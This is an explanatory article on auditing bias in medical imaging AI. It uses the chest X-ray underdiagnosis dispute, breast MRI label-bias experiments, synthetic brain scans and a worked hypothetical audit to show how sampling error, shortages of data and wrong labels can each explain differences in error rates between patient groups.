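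Suppose a hospital's training data include 100 men and 100 women with the same faint shadow on a heart scan. Doctors diagnosed heart disease in 60 of the men and 30 of the women. At least three explanations fit these records:

- The shadow is a weaker sign of disease in women, so the women's true risk is 30%.
- The shadow means a 60% risk for everyone, but doctors missed half of the ill women.
- The shadow means a 60% risk for everyone and all the diagnoses are correct, but many of the ill women went to another hospital.

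With a decision threshold of 50%, a model trained on the records will flag all the men and none of the women. That is the right policy if the first explanation is true, but it misses 60 ill women if the second is true. If the hospital instead assumes that doctors missed ill women and raises every woman's predicted risk to 60%, but the first explanation is true, the model will flag 70 healthy women along with the 30 ill ones.

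An auditor cannot tell from these 200 records alone which explanation is correct. The auditor would need new test results for the 70 undiagnosed women to find out whether doctors missed half the ill women, and the other hospital's records to find out whether ill women went there instead.

This is why Jones and colleagues argue that no method of reducing bias can work for every cause. Each method assumes a particular cause, whether or not its developers say so. Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about measurement. If some kinds of patient are less likely to enter the data, both comparisons of error rates between groups and more elaborate statistical tests can mislead unless the auditor makes assumptions about who is missing.

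### The dispute over chest X-rays

These ambiguities were central to a dispute that began with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 707,626 images from three American collections and counted patients as underdiagnosed if the network labelled their abnormal X-rays "no finding".

Only the Boston collection included patients' race and insurance. In that collection, underdiagnosis was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The NIH collection was an exception, with the most underdiagnosis among men and people over 80, but it had few test images of people that old.

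The team argued that random error could not explain the results, because the network wrongly flagged fewer healthy people in the groups it underdiagnosed more often. They suspected that the disparities came from the data and would appear with any algorithm. They also acknowledged that the labels might reflect underdiagnosis by doctors.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not identify a cause. Most of the patients were White, and the groups differed in age and in their share of healthy X-rays. In the Stanford collection, 7% of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women the figures were 9% and 21%. Doctors might also have mislabelled X-rays from some groups more often than others.

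A difference in health alone could produce the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. If a network learns that young people are usually healthy, it gives them higher scores for "no finding". With a single threshold for everyone, it will miss more of the ill young people and wrongly flag fewer of the healthy ones. This requires the network to recognise age from the image, which chest X-ray networks do well. According to Pfohl and colleagues' analysis, miss rates would be equal if groups differed only in how common the disease was and ill patients' images looked alike in every group.

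The cause of a gap matters because different causes need different repairs. Bernhardt and colleagues say that a developer can correct for differences in age and health by resampling, reweighting or changing thresholds. If doctors systematically missed disease in one group, the most effective repair, and perhaps the only one, is to relabel the images.

They also criticised the test because its images came from the same collections as the training images, so their labels could be wrong in the same way. As with undertesting, a biased network could then appear fair, and one that found missed illnesses could appear to make errors. An auditor could avoid this problem by assuming that the test labels were correct, but then the training labels would be correct too, and the network could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

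The published results fit poorly with the possibility that the network found illnesses doctors had missed in under-served groups. Such a network would appear to overdiagnose these groups, yet they had less overdiagnosis. The results are consistent with either real differences in health or underdiagnosis that the network learned from doctors.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in one reply that year. They had already argued in their original paper that a lower rate of disease does not excuse a higher miss rate, because the patients the model misses still go without care. That is a good reason to act on the gap, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether to change the threshold or relabel the images.

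### Later tests of the X-ray results

To compare similar patients, Glocker, Jones and colleagues resampled the test patients in the Stanford and Boston collections to correct for differences in age and disease between groups (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 2023). This removed some of the differences in error rates. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) says the disparities tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

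Differences in equipment or technique may also contribute to a gap. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that underdiagnosis bias fell when the influence of how the X-rays were taken was reduced. If portable machines produce different images and are used more often for one racial group, an auditor could mistake an effect of the machine for an effect of race.

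But differences in how common disease is may not fully explain the gaps between groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares groups by balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate, which does not directly depend on how many patients are ill. Balanced error was higher in the less represented age and sex groups. It can also rise when a shared threshold suits one group badly, so this result does not prove that a shortage of images caused the gap.

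The gap does not seem specific to one type of network either. When Yang, Liu and colleagues tested a model that matches images with text, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

Matching patients by age and recorded disease still can't show whether the labels were right. Bernhardt and colleagues note that in one comparison with radiologists, the Stanford collection's automatic "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76. The label can also depend on who assigns it and what they look at. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), one annotator who read the reports for about 650 cases labelled 2.5% of them "no finding", while another who looked at the images labelled 19.8% that way.

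### Breast scans with two sets of labels

An auditor can learn more when the same patients have both good and flawed labels. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used 1,506 breast MRI cases in which both radiologists and software had outlined the tumour. The team treated the 16 radiologists' outlines as correct. The software's outlines were less accurate for younger patients.

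The team trained a model on 349 patients from each of three age groups. The table shows average Dice scores (1 means perfect overlap) for the youngest group (40 or under) and the oldest (55 or over).

| Training data | Outlines used for testing | Youngest | Oldest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines, equal numbers | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert outlines, equal numbers | Software | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
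| Expert outlines, equal numbers and difficulty | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Software outlines, equal numbers | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model. Testing it against the software's outlines made the gap look 40% larger than it was, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the software's outlines lowered scores in every age group, but by twice as much in the youngest as in the oldest.

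The gap remained when each age group had equal numbers, so having fewer young patients could not be its only cause. The team then gave each group 143 easy cases and 206 hard ones, and the gap hardly changed. They concluded that young patients' tumours are inherently harder to outline. Tumours in the youngest group were on average 66% larger than in the oldest and varied more in size, although simple measures of their shape were similar.

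This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The team judged difficulty partly by how well the software had outlined each tumour, and the hard cases may have been harder in young patients than in older ones. The radiologists might also have outlined tumours less accurately in dense breasts, which would make some of the remaining gap label bias.

Another experiment suggests that the gap can change without a clear reason. The team replaced some of the expert outlines for older patients with the software's, using only cases where the two closely matched. The gap rose from 0.040 to 0.057, mainly because older patients' scores improved. This rise is as large as the one from the biased ruler, although the team describes the gap as stable. Slightly worse outlines are unlikely to have helped older patients, so some of the change was probably chance. The team used one fixed random seed, and repeating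 the training with others would show how much the gap varies by chance.

### Images with a known bias

Researchers can avoid doubt about a gap's cause by creating the bias themselves. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* describes a method for making artificial brain scans with known signs of disease and known differences between groups. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), Emma Stanley's team used this method to add a misleading feature to 70% of the scans with disease and 30% of those without. The team made some datasets with the feature near the diseased area, some with it far away, and some without it.

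A network could use the feature as a shortcut, but the researchers had added it themselves, so they knew the network should ignore it. They could also compare the network with one trained on the same scans without the feature, which no hospital can do with real patients.

In *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024), Stanley's team measured how much information about the added features each layer of a network contained. The information was present throughout the network, but networks that contained more of it did not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. When the scans had several misleading features, differences in brightness influenced the diagnosis more than differences in brain shape.

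These results support the warning that a model's ability to recognise a patient's group doesn't prove that it uses this information in its predictions. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by contrast, reports larger gaps between groups in networks that encode demographic information more strongly. Both findings can be true, since a correlation across many real models doesn't show how any one of them makes its predictions. Artificial scans are also limited because the method can only add local changes in shape or brightness, while real scans can contain many overlapping differences that nobody designed.

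### A worked audit

An auditor with a real model can still test several explanations in turn. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find heart failure on chest X-rays. Its test set has 400 patients with recorded heart failure in group A and 100 in group B. The model misses 60 of these patients in group A (15%) and 30 in group B (30%).

#### Sampling error

The first step is to check whether chance could explain the gap. Its standard error is:

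√(0.15 × 0.85 / 400 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 5 to 25 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If group B had only 20 ill patients and the model missed 6, the miss rate would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about −5 to 35 points. An auditor who compares many groups can also expect false alarms, about one on average for every 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level.

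Even a large gap can be due to chance. In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) tested a model that predicts which patients will need glaucoma surgery. Among patients who needed surgery, the share the model correctly identified differed by 33 percentage points between groups defined by race and gender. But after adjustment for patients' other characteristics, the disparities were consistent with chance in comparisons based on randomly shuffled data. Souligne and Subbian advise caution because race and gender were only weakly related to the outcome in their data.

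#### Learning curves

Next, the auditor retrains the model with 250, 500 and all 1,000 of group B's training cases, leaving group A's cases unchanged. Averaged over several runs, group B's miss rate is 33%, 31% and 30%. The second doubling lowers the rate half as much as the first, so the rate should level off at about 29%, and recruiting more patients of the same kind would lower it by only about 1 more point.

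The auditor can't measure that floor precisely with 100 ill test patients. But if a shortage of patients had caused most of the gap, the miss rates might have been 42%, 35% and 30%, and could still have fallen much further.

#### A changed model on the same data

The auditor then changes the training but keeps the patients and labels the same. A larger network barely helps, missing 15% of ill patients in group A and 29% in group B. Giving the groups equal weight in training produces miss rates of 16% and 25%, which shrinks the gap from the original 15 points to 9.

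A gap can change greatly with the choice of model even when its original cause is in the data. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,000 simulated patients and a gender difference built into the data. Logistic regression had a gap of 26 percentage points between men and women in the share of positive cases it identified. On the same data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a gap of 6 points, which could be due to chance. The random forest was also less accurate overall (70% against 75%).

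#### Blinded relabelling

Finally, specialists review all the test patients without knowing their group, their original label or the model's prediction. They use a heart ultrasound as well as the X-ray. They confirm every recorded case and find 20 more ill patients in group A and 50 more in group B. The original model had missed 15 of the 20 and 45 of the 50.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
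| Ill according to the records | 400 | 100 |
| Missed by the model | 60 (15%) | 30 (30%) |
| Ill according to the review | 420 | 150 |
| Missed by the model | 75 (18%) | 75 (50%) |

The true gap is 32 points, more than twice what the records showed. If the version with equal weights misses the same 60 extra patients, its true miss rates are 19% and 47%, so it is hardly an improvement.

To find out whether the wrong labels caused the gap, the hospital has specialists relabel the training cases too, then repeats the standard training. Against the corrected test labels, the new model misses 17% of ill patients in group A and 24% in group B. Most of the gap therefore came from the labels. The remaining 7 points could be due to chance.

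The earlier learning curve was misleading because it measured how well the model predicted the doctors' records. An auditor would do better to check for sampling error first, then relabel a sample of patients, and then draw the learning curves.

#### When the relabelling is wrong

Specialists can share the original doctors' mistakes. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes an audit of a chest X-ray model for which eight radiologists labelled 500 patients. Their rate of disagreement was similar across most groups but differed more by age, and the auditors concluded that labelling errors were probably not a major cause of the model's bias. But agreement among the radiologists can't rule out a mistake that all eight made.

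People who label images can also apply different standards. In the 650 cases compared in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, one labeller recorded an enlarged heart in 153 and another in only 21. A hospital that hired just one of them could reach the wrong conclusion about its labels. An independent test, such as the heart ultrasound in the example, is better evidence than another opinion on the same image.

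A hospital that can't afford to relabel its training data may still benefit from a smaller set of corrected cases. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated wrong labels for one group of mammograms. Using correct rather than biased labels to choose the model's decision threshold notably changed the groups' results.

### What each result can and can't show

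The table lists what an auditor might find and how a hospital could misread it. Group B has the higher miss rate.

| Result | What it suggests | What it can't exclude | Harm from the wrong repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is within sampling error | Chance could explain it | A real gap that the test set is too small to show | Retraining to remove a chance gap could create a real one |
| Group B's errors fall steeply as its cases increase | Too few patients | Wrong labels that the model is learning to copy | More patients with wrong labels teach the model the same mistakes more precisely |
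| Group B's errors level off | Wrong labels, a rigid model or uninformative images | A benefit from kinds of patients who are missing from the data | Recruiting more of the same patients uses up money and delays a useful repair |
| The gap shrinks with different training | The training procedure contributes | A fault in the data that the new training offsets | The hospital may stop looking and leave wrong labels in place |
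| The gap persists with every method tried | The cause is in the data or the disease | A better method that nobody tried | Forcing error rates to match may only make the model worse for group A |
| Specialists correct more labels in group B | Label bias | Mistakes the specialists share with the original doctors | If they overdiagnose group B, its patients may get unnecessary treatment |
| Specialists correct few labels in either group | The labels are probably not the main cause | Shared mistakes, and ill people who never had a scan | Relabelling the whole training set would cost a great deal and help nobody |

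More than one row can apply to the same model, and the separate effects may not add up to the whole gap. In the worked audit, equal weighting removed 6 points of the gap while the labels were wrong, but it might remove none after the hospital corrects them.

G-AUDIT and the split into noise, misfit and variance can also narrow the possibilities, but neither can show that the recorded diagnoses are right.

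### How often researchers look

Many studies don't take even the first step in such an audit. In *Machine Learning and Public Health*, Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025) reviewed 35 Dutch papers from 2021 to early 2025 that trained models for public health. None reported model errors by group or carried out a formal audit. Thirty-one papers (89%) didn't mention fairness, 30 (86%) didn't mention sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or disability, and 20 (57%) didn't identify any group at risk.

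The papers were better at describing ordinary research methods. Twenty-three (66%) explained in at least moderate detail how participants were chosen and how missing data were handled. None of them discussed whether those choices left out some groups more than others.

The review covers one country, and most of its papers concern public health rather than diagnosing individual patients, so the percentages may not apply to hospital models. The two reviewers had to judge how thoroughly each paper discussed a subject, and their initial scores agreed 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the question. Only two of the 35 studies involved models already in use. Anyone adopting one of the others would first have to find out whether its error rates differ between groups.
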